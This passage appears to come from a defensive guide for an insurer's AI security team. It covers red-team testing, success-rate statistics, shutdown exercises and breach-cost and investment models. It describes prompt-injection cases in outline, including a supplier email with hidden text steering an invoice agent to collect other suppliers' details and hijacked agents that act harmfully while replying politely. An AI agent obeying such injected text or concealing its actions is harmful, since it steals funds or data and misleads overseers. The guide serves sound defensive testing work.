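The team should agree the terms of a test in writing before it begins. Otherwise people will be tempted to discount an awkward result afterwards. The terms for System C might be as follows.

| Term | Test of System C |
|---|---|
| Starting access | One approved supplier's email account, and nothing inside the insurer |
| Harmful result that counts as success | The payment system releases money the insurer doesn't owe, or another supplier's bank details leave by email |
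| Attempts | 300 prepared emails, then five campaigns of two days each |
| Freedom to adapt | None with the prepared emails; in the campaigns, testers can change their approach after every reply |
| Consequence | Any success delays the release until the team has fixed the cause and tested again |

The insurer runs the test on a copy of System C with invented suppliers and a payment system that moves no real money. The copy needs the same prompt, model version, tools and limits as the live system. Testers may also ask to see the system prompt. A patient criminal could eventually work out much of it, so showing it to the testers saves time, but the report should state that they had it.

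Ready-made testing tools are built on assumptions about who is attacking and what they want. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, based on a review of 23 tools and related resources, warns that a tool built for one threat can mislead a team worried about another. For example, a tool that checks for offensive replies could give System C a perfect score without testing whether an attacker can steal from it.

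### Testing words and testing actions

The simplest AI tests send an attack prompt to a model and check the text it returns. A test of the whole system sends the same attack through a route an attacker would use, such as email, then checks the payment records, outgoing mail and database log to see what happened.

Testing the model alone and testing the whole system can give very different results. For the poisoned email that the insurer's developer replayed, the attack success rate would have been 31 per cent for the model alone and zero for the whole system. The 31 per cent is still useful, because the insurer can see from it how much it depends on the payment system.

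An AI agent can also write a harmless reply while taking a harmful action. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. They succeeded with every model tested. A tester who read only System C's polite reply to a supplier would miss the email it had sent to someone else.

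Tests of actions matter more to a blue team because losses come from actions, and because the team can change tools and permissions even when it can't change a hosted model. The difference is smaller for System B, because a false promise to a customer or a sentence revealing someone's illness is itself harmful.

Controls in ordinary code need a different kind of test. A payment limit produces the same result every time, so trying a $6,000 payment 300 times reveals no more than trying it once. The tester should look for cases the programmer forgot, such as a payment of exactly $5,000, an eleventh payment just after midnight, a second payment for the same invoice, or a payment requested late on a Friday and released on Saturday.

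### What 50 failed attacks establish

Suppose a tester attacks System B 50 times and never succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 6 per cent. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 50 times. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 5.8 per cent

If all 50 attempts fail, the upper limit on the success rate at 95 per cent confidence is the rate above which 50 straight failures would be less than 5 per cent likely. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 6 per cent here.

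The detection calculation for System B assumed four attacks a day. At a success rate of 5.8 per cent, that would mean 0.23 successes a day, or about one every four days. The real rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out one this high.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the success rate | Time between successes at four attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 4 days |
| 299 | 1% | 25 days |
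| 2,995 | 0.1% | 250 days |

If one attempt in 50 succeeds, the observed success rate is 2 per cent and the upper limit rises to about 9 per cent.

Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes many more attempts than setting an upper limit on the rate for one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If System C fails two of its 300 prepared attacks before an update and five afterwards, the difference may be due to chance, and the team will learn more by reading the five failures than by comparing the percentages.

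### When attempts are not independent

Testers often produce 50 attempts by taking five ideas and rewording each ten times. If one wording fails, the others will probably fail too, so these attempts give less information than 50 unrelated ones would. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wordings per idea and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten wordings and *ρ* = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 50 attempts are equivalent to about 26 unrelated ones, and the upper limit rises from 6 to roughly 11 per cent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model where the similarity is large. The insurer's 300 emails should therefore come from many ideas, perhaps 60 with five wordings each.

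The calculation doesn't work for attackers who learn, because their chance of success changes with each reply they read. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this effect in early experiments on an agent that used a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers then used some of the tasks to design new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Current models are harder to hijack, but the insurer still shouldn't rely on its prepared emails alone.

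Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57 to 80 per cent when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost always have succeeded. The attacks must therefore have failed repeatedly on some tasks and succeeded on others, so a single average doesn't describe any of the tasks very well.

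Kaur argues that a whole campaign counts as one attempt, even if the tester sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply. A second attempt means starting again with a different person or approach. Counted this way, the insurer's five campaigns could all fail even if the true success rate were as high as 45 per cent. Bringing that upper limit below 10 per cent would take 29 failed campaigns, or 58 days of skilled testing, which few insurers would pay for. Campaigns are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that there are none.

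A failed campaign is also weak evidence that the protections work if the tester was unskilled. Running the same campaign against a copy with the protections switched off can check for this. If a tester breaks weak systems 90 per cent of the time and strong ones 10 per cent, failure is nine times as likely against a strong system (90 per cent against 10), so it is real evidence of strength. If the tester instead breaks strong systems 85 per cent of the time, failure is only one and a half times as likely (15 per cent against 10), and the insurer has learned little about whether its system is weak or strong.

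Even good tests can't cover everything people will try. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models in the Gray Swan competition, and at least one attack worked on every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A team choosing published attacks for its collection should therefore prefer those that have worked on robust models.

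### Exercising detection and response together

Detection rules and playbooks can each look sound but fail when used together. CoSAI recommends both tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, and live exercises, in which one group attacks with prompts while another defends. A tabletop exercise costs little and will reveal that two managers each think the other can switch off System C, but it takes a live exercise to reveal that the switch doesn't work.

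Few organisations seem to have tested whether they can shut down their AI systems. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for doing so, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Fifty-six per cent didn't know how long a shutdown would take, but the more than 3,400 respondents included auditors and privacy staff, some of whom would have no reason to know (ISACA, 2026). ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 32 per cent believed they could stop a system within an hour, though many of them had probably never checked.

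The insurer runs its exercise on the live System C. It registers a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the insurer, so any payment comes back. The heads of the blue team and accounts payable agree on the date and the attack, and either can call it off. The duty analyst doesn't know about the exercise, so another member of the team watches, ready to step in before the analyst phones the bank or a regulator.

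| Time | What happened | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The dummy supplier's email arrives, with hidden text telling the agent to collect other suppliers' details | |
| 10:04 | The agent looks up too many suppliers; the detection rule suspends the job and sends an alert | Within 5 minutes |
| 10:46 | The analyst opens the alert | Within 15 minutes of the alert |
| 10:57 | The analyst blocks the agent's payments and revokes its tokens | Within 30 minutes of the alert |
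| 11:09 | The supplier database stops accepting a token issued at 10:54 | As soon as the analyst revokes it |

The alert fired on time, but stopping the agent took 53 minutes, and nobody opened the alert for the first 42. A better detector wouldn't have helped, so the insurer needs the alert to ring a phone.

The off switch only partly worked. To simulate theft, the observer had kept a copy of one token, which continued to open supplier records for 12 minutes after the analyst revoked it. The database checked the token's expiry time but did not check with the login system whether it had been revoked. The developers can add that check or issue tokens that last five minutes. The team then repeats that part of the exercise and holds the next exercise at a weekend. It should also time how long accounts staff take to start paying urgent invoices by hand, because an analyst who fears stopping the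 business will hesitate to use the switch.

### When to use outside testers

The insurer's own staff can run the prepared attacks and most exercises. Outside testers are worth their fee before an agent is first given control over money or sensitive records, after a major redesign, or when nobody in-house has the skill to run an adaptive campaign. They also have less reason than the developers to want the system to pass. ETSI says organisations should use independent testers with technical skills relevant to the system.

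Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers can't tell whether a supplier can test a real system or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* lists signs of good and bad vendors for testing chatbots and agents with tools. Common specifications would also help. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked work on them second for cost-effectiveness, although some of that paper's authors sell red teaming.

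The insurer should write its demands into the contract. The report must contain:

- the exact system tested, including the model version, prompt, tools and permissions
- the access and information the testers had, and whether they could adapt
- the number of attempts and successes for each harmful result, with a definition of an attempt
- the upper limit on the success rate, and how similar the attempts were
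- the results of the same attacks with the protections off
- the full text and logs of every success, so that the insurer can repeat it
- a retest after the fixes

Test results need clear definitions because the same term can refer to different counts. Kaur cites a document for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar differences among AI developers. One result concerned repeated runs of a single task, while others counted a task as solved if any of up to 30 attempts succeeded. A reported rate of 0 per cent can't be interpreted without the number of attempts.

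### What to report each quarter

The budget owner needs a few figures that would change if protection got better or worse. The insurer reports five.

| Measure | Last quarter |
|---|---|
| AI systems tested since their last significant change | 2 of 3 |
| Harmful results in tests of System C | 0 of 300 prepared emails; 1 of 5 campaigns |
| Time from alert to stopping the agent, in the latest exercise | 53 minutes |
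| Serious findings fixed and retested by the deadline | 5 of 8 |
| Genuine invoices that System C still handled correctly in testing | 244 of 250 |

The fourth figure matters because AI flaws often go unfixed. CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe* (2026) reports that customers of the testing company Cobalt had fixed only 38 per cent of high-risk findings in language-model systems, the lowest share for any type of application Cobalt tests. The fifth figure is needed because a team could improve the second by making the agent useless.

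The number of prompts a filter blocks is easy to collect but is a poor measure of whether the filter works. It rises when attacks increase and when the filter starts blocking innocent customers, and it falls when attackers find wording that gets through. Security chiefs' confidence in their protections is also a poor measure. In a Horizon3.ai survey reported by CIO Influence, 97 per cent of them trusted their endpoint protection to detect an attacker, but only 12 per cent reported testing it in the previous three months.

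An average attack success rate can mislead too. CAISI's 57 per cent averaged attacks that sent a harmless email with attacks that stole a user's files and demanded a ransom for them. A team could lower that average by fixing only the harmless case. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons between suppliers are often unsound too, because the tests measure different things. The insurer should report each harmful result separately and compare it only with earlier runs of the same test.

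## Estimating the losses that protection would prevent

The tests measure how often an attack works and how long the blue team takes to stop it, but the insurer's budget owner needs a dollar figure to weigh AI security against a new claims system or more fraud investigators. The blue team therefore has to estimate what attacks would cost the insurer if it added no further protection.

### Expected annual loss

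Expected annual loss is the yearly chance of an incident multiplied by its average cost. Insurers price policies in much the same way. If one house in 500 burns down each year and a fire costs $300,000 on average, the expected annual loss is $600 per house, so the yearly premium must be at least that.

Suppose the customer assistant (System B) has a 20 per cent chance each year of a serious data breach that would cost $5 million. The expected annual loss is 0.2 × $5 million, or $1 million. The insurer's accounts will never show that figure, because the loss in any year will be either zero or $5 million.

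This makes the estimate hard to check against experience. Five years without a breach are consistent with any yearly chance up to about 45 per cent, by the same calculation that applies to five failed test campaigns. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent, the chance of five such years in a row is 33 per cent (0.8 to the power of five), and a budget owner who had seen them might reasonably question the spending.

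### Writing a scenario for the customer assistant

Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of "prompt injection", because the term covers both a customer who gets System B to write a rude poem and a thief who copies thousands of policy records. A usable scenario names the attacker, the method, the asset, the harm and the period. The insurer writes:

> Within the next 12 months, a criminal with an ordinary customer login uses prompt injection to make System B disclose other customers' policy records, and uses a script to repeat the request and copy about 25,000 of them. The insurer finds out weeks later and has to inform the customers and the regulator.

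The team also has to record which protections the scenario assumes. This one describes System B before the insurer limited retrieval to the logged-in customer's own records, because the aim is to estimate what such a change is worth. After the change, the scenario needs a new, much lower estimate.

Scenarios should not overlap. If another scenario covers an intruder who steals the same records with an employee's password, the team has to separate the two causes or it will count some losses twice.

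### The FAIR method

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used method for putting numbers on a scenario like this. Its two main inputs are how often the loss occurs in a year and how much it costs each time. The analyst gives each as a range instead of a single figure.

When the frequency is hard to judge directly, the analyst splits it into the number of attempts a year and the share that succeed. The insurer counts only sustained attempts to copy records. It leaves out most of the four attacks a day that it assumed when judging its detector, since those are mainly people trying their luck. It expects two sustained attempts a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, which gives 0.2 losses a year. (The chance of at least one loss is 19 per cent, which the insurer rounds to 20.)

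FAIR also divides the cost of an incident into primary and secondary losses. Primary losses fall directly on the organisation, such as the cost of the investigation and of extra phone staff while the assistant is off. Secondary losses come from other people's reactions, such as customers leaving, regulators imposing fines and claimants suing. Because secondary losses do not follow every incident, their probability is estimated separately.

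Analysts usually enter a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for each input. A program then draws thousands of random combinations and shows how the yearly losses are spread. The insurer can do a rough version by hand with three sizes of breach.

| Outcome in one year | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | 80% | $0 | $0 |
| Small breach: the team stops it early and few customers leave | 12% | $2 million | $240,000 |
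| Medium breach: the regulator investigates | 6% | $6 million | $360,000 |
| Large breach: customers sue and many leave | 2% | $20 million | $400,000 |
| Expected annual loss | | | $1,000,000 |

The average breach in this table costs $5 million, but the median is $2 million because 60 per cent of breaches are small. The large breach, which the insurer expects once in 50 years, accounts for 40 per cent of the expected loss and is the outcome the insurer knows least about. If the blue team and the finance department disagree about the total, they should probably review that row first.

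The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, has adapted it for AI as FAIR-AIR. The arithmetic is the same, but the analyst first identifies the source of exposure, such as staff using unapproved tools, a model the organisation rents, a model it built itself, or attackers who use AI. An AI system can also cause a loss without an attacker, as when System B promises a customer cover that the policy excludes. In such cases, the analyst can count conversations instead of attacks and estimate the share that go wrong.

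The inputs to a loss estimate are harder to support with evidence for AI systems, because a few failed test campaigns would not confirm a 10 per cent success rate and the AI model may soon change. Good logs help because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, an organisation that cannot reconstruct what its agents did cannot know what its controls over them are worth.

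The main benefit of FAIR is that people have to argue about particular numbers, such as two attempts a year, instead of whether a risk is "high" or "medium", though those numbers may still be guesses.

### What IBM's breach study measured

The insurer can check the $5 million against IBM's annual study of breach costs. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the study as the report that security teams use to justify their budgets. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that the Ponemon Institute, a research company, studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and that IBM sponsored and analysed the work. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that the researchers held 3,558 interviews in 17 industries.

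The costs in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) are estimates by the people interviewed, not figures from company accounts. According to the report's method section, interviewees mark a position on a number line for each of four types of cost: detecting and escalating the breach, notifying people, responding afterwards, and lost business. The researchers extrapolate the value of lost customers.

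*IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches* (Joos, 2026) gives the averages with and without AI. The other figures below come from ComplexDiscovery.

| Type of breach | Average cost |
|---|---|
| All breaches | $4.99 million |
| Incidents involving AI | $5.33 million |
| Incidents not involving AI | $4.70 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) | $6.07 million |
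| Financial services, which include insurers | $6.29 million |
| United States | $11.5 million |

The insurer's $5 million is close to the overall average. The study also puts the cost of stolen customer data at $192 a record, so 25,000 records would cost $4.8 million. This is a rough check, because investigators and lawyers cost much the same whether a thief took 5,000 records or 25,000. IBM also warns against applying a per-record cost to breaches of millions of records.

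Budget papers sometimes quote the same study's average of $6.04 million for malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI. Most of these breaches involved deepfakes, AI-enabled malware or AI-written phishing, and they may have had nothing to do with the victim's own AI systems. *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, even gives $6 million as the average for all breaches, so a blue team should check any figure from the study against IBM's own pages.

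### How far the breach figures can be used

Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 21 per cent of the breaches in the study involved the compromise of AI systems. Every organisation in the study had a breach, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how likely a breach is, and the 21 per cent is close to the insurer's 20 per cent only by coincidence. If 5 per cent of similar companies had a breach in a given year, and 21 per cent of those breaches involved AI, the yearly chance of an AI breach would be about 1 per cent. Calculating the real figure would require knowing how many companies had no breach.

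The sample is also a poor guide to organisations in general. According to IBM's 2025 edition, the sampling was not scientific, margins of error cannot be applied, and the sample probably leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. The researchers also left out very small and very large breaches. The largest breach in the 2026 study involved 115,380 records, according to Security Management. The insurer handles about 120,000 claims a year and probably holds far more than 115,380 records, so its worst-case breach would probably be larger than any in the study.

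IBM defines a breach as an event that puts confidential records at risk. Payment fraud by a hijacked invoice agent (System C) would not count unless it also exposed records. The payment caps are a better starting point for estimating losses from that system.

The $630,000 difference between $5.33 million and $4.70 million is also not a measure of what an attack on a model adds to the cost of a breach. If every breach belongs to one of the two groups, about 46 per cent must have involved AI for the overall average to be $4.99 million. That is more than twice the 21 per cent in which an AI system was compromised, so the AI group seems to include something else, perhaps incidents with unapproved AI tools, which 43 per cent of the organisations reported. Companies that use more AI may also be larger, and larger companies tend to have more expensive breaches.

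The averages for particular attacks come from small groups. Twenty-one per cent of 602 is about 126 organisations. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a corrected reprint of the ComplexDiscovery article, says that the two most common types of AI incident each made up 27 per cent. Prompt injection was not one of them, so its $5.89 million average probably comes from fewer than 34 organisations, and two or three expensive cases could have raised it considerably.

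### The 92 per cent without proper access controls

The study's most quoted finding about AI is that 92 per cent of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. To estimate how many of these breaches the controls would have prevented, we also need to know what share of the other organisations lacked them. If that share were also 92 per cent, organisations with proper controls would have had AI-related breaches at the same rate as those without.

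IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40 per cent of all 602 organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data, so 60 per cent did not. If both figures refer to the same controls, the organisations divide roughly as follows.

| | No access controls | Access controls | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related breach | 116 | 10 | 92% |
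| Other breach only | 245 | 231 | 51% |

Controls were missing at 92 per cent of the organisations that had an AI-related breach and 51 per cent of those that did not, a gap much smaller than the headline suggests but still large. On these numbers, AI-related breaches were nearly eight times as common among organisations without controls (116 of 361) as among those with them (10 of 241).

That ratio probably overstates how much the controls help, because the two questions seem to differ. Emerging Europe says "proper" controls include role-based access and multifactor authentication, but an organisation with something weaker could have counted itself among the 40 per cent. People who have just been through an AI breach are also more likely to call their controls inadequate. But companies that barely use AI have neither controls nor AI breaches, which makes the controls look less useful than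 they are. The finding is a reason to check access controls early, but the insurer shouldn't use it to calculate how much risk the controls remove.

IBM sells identity, encryption and data security products, and the page that reports these findings ends with links to some of them. This affects which findings IBM highlights, though ComplexDiscovery points out that it does not make the data wrong. For example, IBM names identity and access management among the factors that most reduce costs, and reports that breaches cost $225,622 less than average where it was in use. The study looked at each factor separately and did not adjust for differences between the companies, so the budget owner should not enter that sum as a saving.

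### Better sources for the chance and the cost

The insurer would learn more from median costs and insurance claims. An average is useful for calculating expected loss, but a few very large breaches can pull it far above what most victims pay, as in the three-size example. With both the average and the median, the blue team could tell how much of its estimate depends on these rare breaches.

Cyber insurers know how many customers they cover and how many made a claim, so their records can supply a yearly claim frequency. An insurance broker may be able to get figures for businesses of a similar size. Claims records leave out losses too small to claim for and much of the cost of lost customers, and they may not show whether an AI system was involved.

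Even an insurance quote is evidence of how likely a loss is. Suppose an underwriter offers $5 million of cover for System B's scenario at $60,000 a year. At that price, the underwriter would lose money on average if the yearly chance of a $5 million loss were above 1.2 per cent, so it must believe the chance is far below 20 per cent. A blue team that estimated 20 per cent should then find out what the underwriter knows that it doesn't, or what the policy excludes.

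### The estimate across a range of inputs

Until the insurer has better data, it should show the budget owner how the result changes with the inputs.

| Yearly chance | $2 million loss | $5 million loss | $10 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 40% | $800,000 | $2,000,000 | $4,000,000 |

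The largest estimate in the table is 40 times the smallest, and none of the inputs is absurd. Halving the chance of a breach would be worth $50,000 a year under the lowest estimate and $2 million a year under the highest. Some decisions can still be made without agreeing on the inputs. For example, a change that halves the chance for $20,000 a year is worth making under every estimate in the table.

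The chance also varies over time. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, model attacks that arrive in bursts, as happens after someone discovers a new flaw. In their example, each attack sets off 0.6 further attacks on average, which raises the long-run rate of attacks from 27 to 67.5. In their model, protection also loses value as technology changes, and a defender who spends more after an attack does better than one who follows a fixed plan. They assume that breaches during a burst cost no more than others, partly because there is too little public data on losses, and they acknowledge that this may be unrealistic.

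The insurer's annual estimate can therefore go out of date in a week. If someone publishes a working attack on an assistant like System B, the blue team should revise the 20 per cent straight away.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

An expected loss of $1 million does not justify spending $1 million on protection, because no realistic amount of spending would remove all the risk. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much is worth spending if each additional dollar buys less protection than the last. Their model is now the standard starting point for this question.

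The model starts with the chance of a breach at the present level of protection, *v*, and the loss from a breach, *L*. (Gordon and Loeb multiply the loss by the chance that anyone attacks. The insurer treats an attack on System B as certain, so *L* is the full $5 million.) The organisation then spends a further amount *z*, and the chance of a breach falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). One of the two formulas they studied is:

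*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β

The constants α and β describe how productive the spending is. With β = 1 and α = 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, and $200,000 reduces it to a third. The net benefit is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent:

Net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

For System B, with *v* = 0.2 and *L* = $5 million, the results are as follows.

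| Extra spending | Chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| $216,000 | 6.3% | $316,000 | $468,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| $500,000 | 3.3% | $167,000 | $333,000 |
| $900,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $0 |

The best amount is where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Below it, the insurer is passing up savings, and above it, each dollar saves less than it costs. With β = 1, the condition is:

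*v*α*L* / (α*z* + 1)² = 1

Here *v*α*L* is 10, so α*z* + 1 is the square root of 10, or 3.16, and *z* is about $216,000. That leaves an expected loss of about $316,000, and reducing it further would cost more than it would save. The exact amount matters little, since spending $300,000 instead would reduce the net benefit by less than $18,000. Spending $900,000 would leave the insurer no better off than spending nothing.

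Gordon and Loeb proved that for both of their formulas the best amount to spend is always less than 1/*e* (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss. For System B, the limit is $368,000. When β = 1, the limit is lower, at 25 per cent.

Under their other formula, *S*(*z*, *v*) = *v*^(α*z* + 1), very vulnerable assets are so expensive to protect that the organisation may do better to spend its money on moderately vulnerable ones. Prompt injection may be such a case, which would be another reason to put permission limits before filters.

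### When the 37 per cent limit holds

Gordon and Loeb did not know whether the limit applied to every formula that met their general conditions. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that it holds whenever the chance of a breach is log-convex in spending, meaning that each further dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it.

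Suppose the best amount to spend is *z*\* and the expected loss that remains after spending it is *R*. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/*R* of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the original expected loss was at least *R* multiplied by *e*^(*z*\*/*R*). The best amount is therefore at most *xe*^(−*x*) of the original expected loss, where *x* is *z*\*/*R*. That expression is largest when *x* = 1, where it equals 1/*e*.

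Lelarge gives a reason to expect this pattern. If protections work independently, each one cuts the remaining chance of a breach by some fraction, and a sensible buyer chooses the best value first. But many AI protections are not independent. Prompt logging prevents little until somebody also pays an analyst to respond to the alerts, so the second purchase can remove a larger share of the risk than the first.

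Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases that exceed the limit. In one family of cases, a large enough sum removes the threat completely. For System B, suppose that spending $1 million would eliminate the risk, and that the chance of a breach is proportional to the square of the share of that sum still unspent. The best amount to spend is then $500,000, or half the expected loss. Willemson showed that the best amount can be arbitrarily close to half the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, and close to 100 per cent of it if one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve is relaxed. Willemson also credits Hausken with earlier counterexamples, which used curves on which spending becomes more productive before it becomes less so.

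The limit also fails when protection can only be bought in large amounts. If the only way to secure System B were a service that cost $600,000 a year and removed 90 per cent of the risk, it would save $900,000 and be worth buying, even though it would cost 60 per cent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb state that their result depends on there being no new fixed costs. They also assume a company that cares only about average outcomes, so a business that one breach could bankrupt has reason to spend more.

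Attackers in the model do not react to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the full potential loss. The best policy can also jump from spending nothing to spending heavily.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* nevertheless applies the limit to controls on AI agents, and concludes that a programme spending more than a third of expected harm is "over-insuring". That conclusion is too strong, because the published exceptions include several conditions common in AI security, such as fixed costs and measures that only work together. The insurer should examine a proposal above 37 per cent more closely, but should not reject it for that reason alone.

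### Estimating what the spending would achieve

The insurer can defend its figures for *v* and *L* to some extent, but it has much less evidence for α. The value of 0.00001 comes from an illustration by Gordon and Loeb, and changing it has a large effect. The table keeps the expected loss at $1 million and β at 1.

| Spending needed to halve the chance of a breach (1/α) | Best amount to spend | Remaining expected loss |
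|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | $216,000 | $316,000 |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

A budget owner cannot determine the right budget from the size of the risk alone, because it also depends on the price of protection. For the same risk, a small budget prevents most of the losses if protection is very cheap, but the insurer should spend nothing if it is very expensive.

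*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, acknowledges that there is no absolute procedure for determining how productive security spending is. Willemson goes further and sees no reason to assume that either of the original formulas describes a real case.

The problem is worse for AI because tests may not give a reliable α. A filter that halves the success rate of a fixed list of attacks may do far less against an attacker who adapts. A control's cost is also a poor guide to its effect. Limiting System B's retrieval to the logged-in customer's data might take a developer two weeks and remove most of the risk in the scenario, while a filter subscription could cost more and remove little.

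The model also assumes that spending reduces only the chance of a breach, but many of the best AI protections reduce its size. System C's payment caps, for example, limit what a hijacking can cost but do not stop it. The insurer can still value these protections by calculating the expected loss with and without them. Work that improves other controls, such as an inventory of AI systems, is harder to value because, as *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) notes, the model was designed for independent technical controls.

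The right amount to spend is likely to change as the insurer uses more AI. In the theoretical model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the best defence spending per unit of AI deployed is √(capability × loss from a breach) − 1. If the product of capability and loss rises from 4 to 9, spending per unit doubles from 1 to 2. Like Gordon and Loeb's model, this one depends on quantities nobody has measured, but it suggests that a more capable agent may need a larger security budget before it produces any return.

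*Investing in Cybersecurity* suggests dividing the money into equal portions and estimating what each additional one would save, which doesn't require a formula. The insurer could use portions of $50,000. If α were 0.00001, the first would save about $333,000, the second $167,000, the third $100,000 and the fourth $67,000. The fifth would save only $48,000, so the insurer would stop at $200,000, close to the $216,000 from the formula. In practice, the blue team would replace these savings with its own estimate for each proposed measure, and write down the reason for each so that it can compare the estimates with test results a year later.

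## Deciding what to fund, and in what order

A budget owner should first meet legal and contractual duties, then change the settings of tools the organisation already owns, then pay for staff time, and buy new products last. This order is better than simply approving the proposals with the largest savings, even when loss estimates are available. The budget owner should also ask whether each AI system is worth running at all.

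### Legal and contractual duties

Legal duties come first because an organisation cannot weigh them against expected loss. It must comply or stop the activity. Most security laws require a result but do not specify the method, so a legal duty justifies funding only the cheapest measure that meets it, which may not be the product a supplier is offering.

The insurer's most pressing duties come from laws that are not specific to AI. The GDPR requires security in proportion to the risk to personal data, and DORA requires financial firms to manage and test the security of their computer systems. The insurer would struggle to justify to a regulator letting the customer assistant (System B) read every customer's records when a developer could prevent that in two weeks. It therefore restricts the assistant's access at once and pays for the work from its ordinary IT budget. The blue team estimates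 that this cuts the expected annual loss in System B's data-theft scenario from $1 million to $200,000.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act imposes a cybersecurity duty, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must make these systems resistant to outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the current dates.

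| Date | Rules that apply from then | Effect on the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act | System B must tell customers they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Transparency rules for some older systems that generate content | Mainly a matter for the model's provider |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex | Probably none for Systems A, B and C |
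| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products | None |

Clancy (2026) notes in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the amendment left the August 2026 date for chatbot disclosure unchanged. The high-risk list includes credit scoring, as well as risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. None of the insurer's three systems does these things, though its lawyers should confirm that. A new model for pricing health policies would have to meet Article 15 by December 2027, and the insurer should include that work in the cost of building it.

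Suppliers cannot yet offer a product that guarantees compliance with Article 15. Systems that conform to the EU's official standards are presumed to comply, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment did little except give the EU more time.

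Contracts can impose stricter duties than the law. For example, a broker that sends customers to System B might require the insurer to report a breach within 24 hours, and the insurer would need usable logs to do so.

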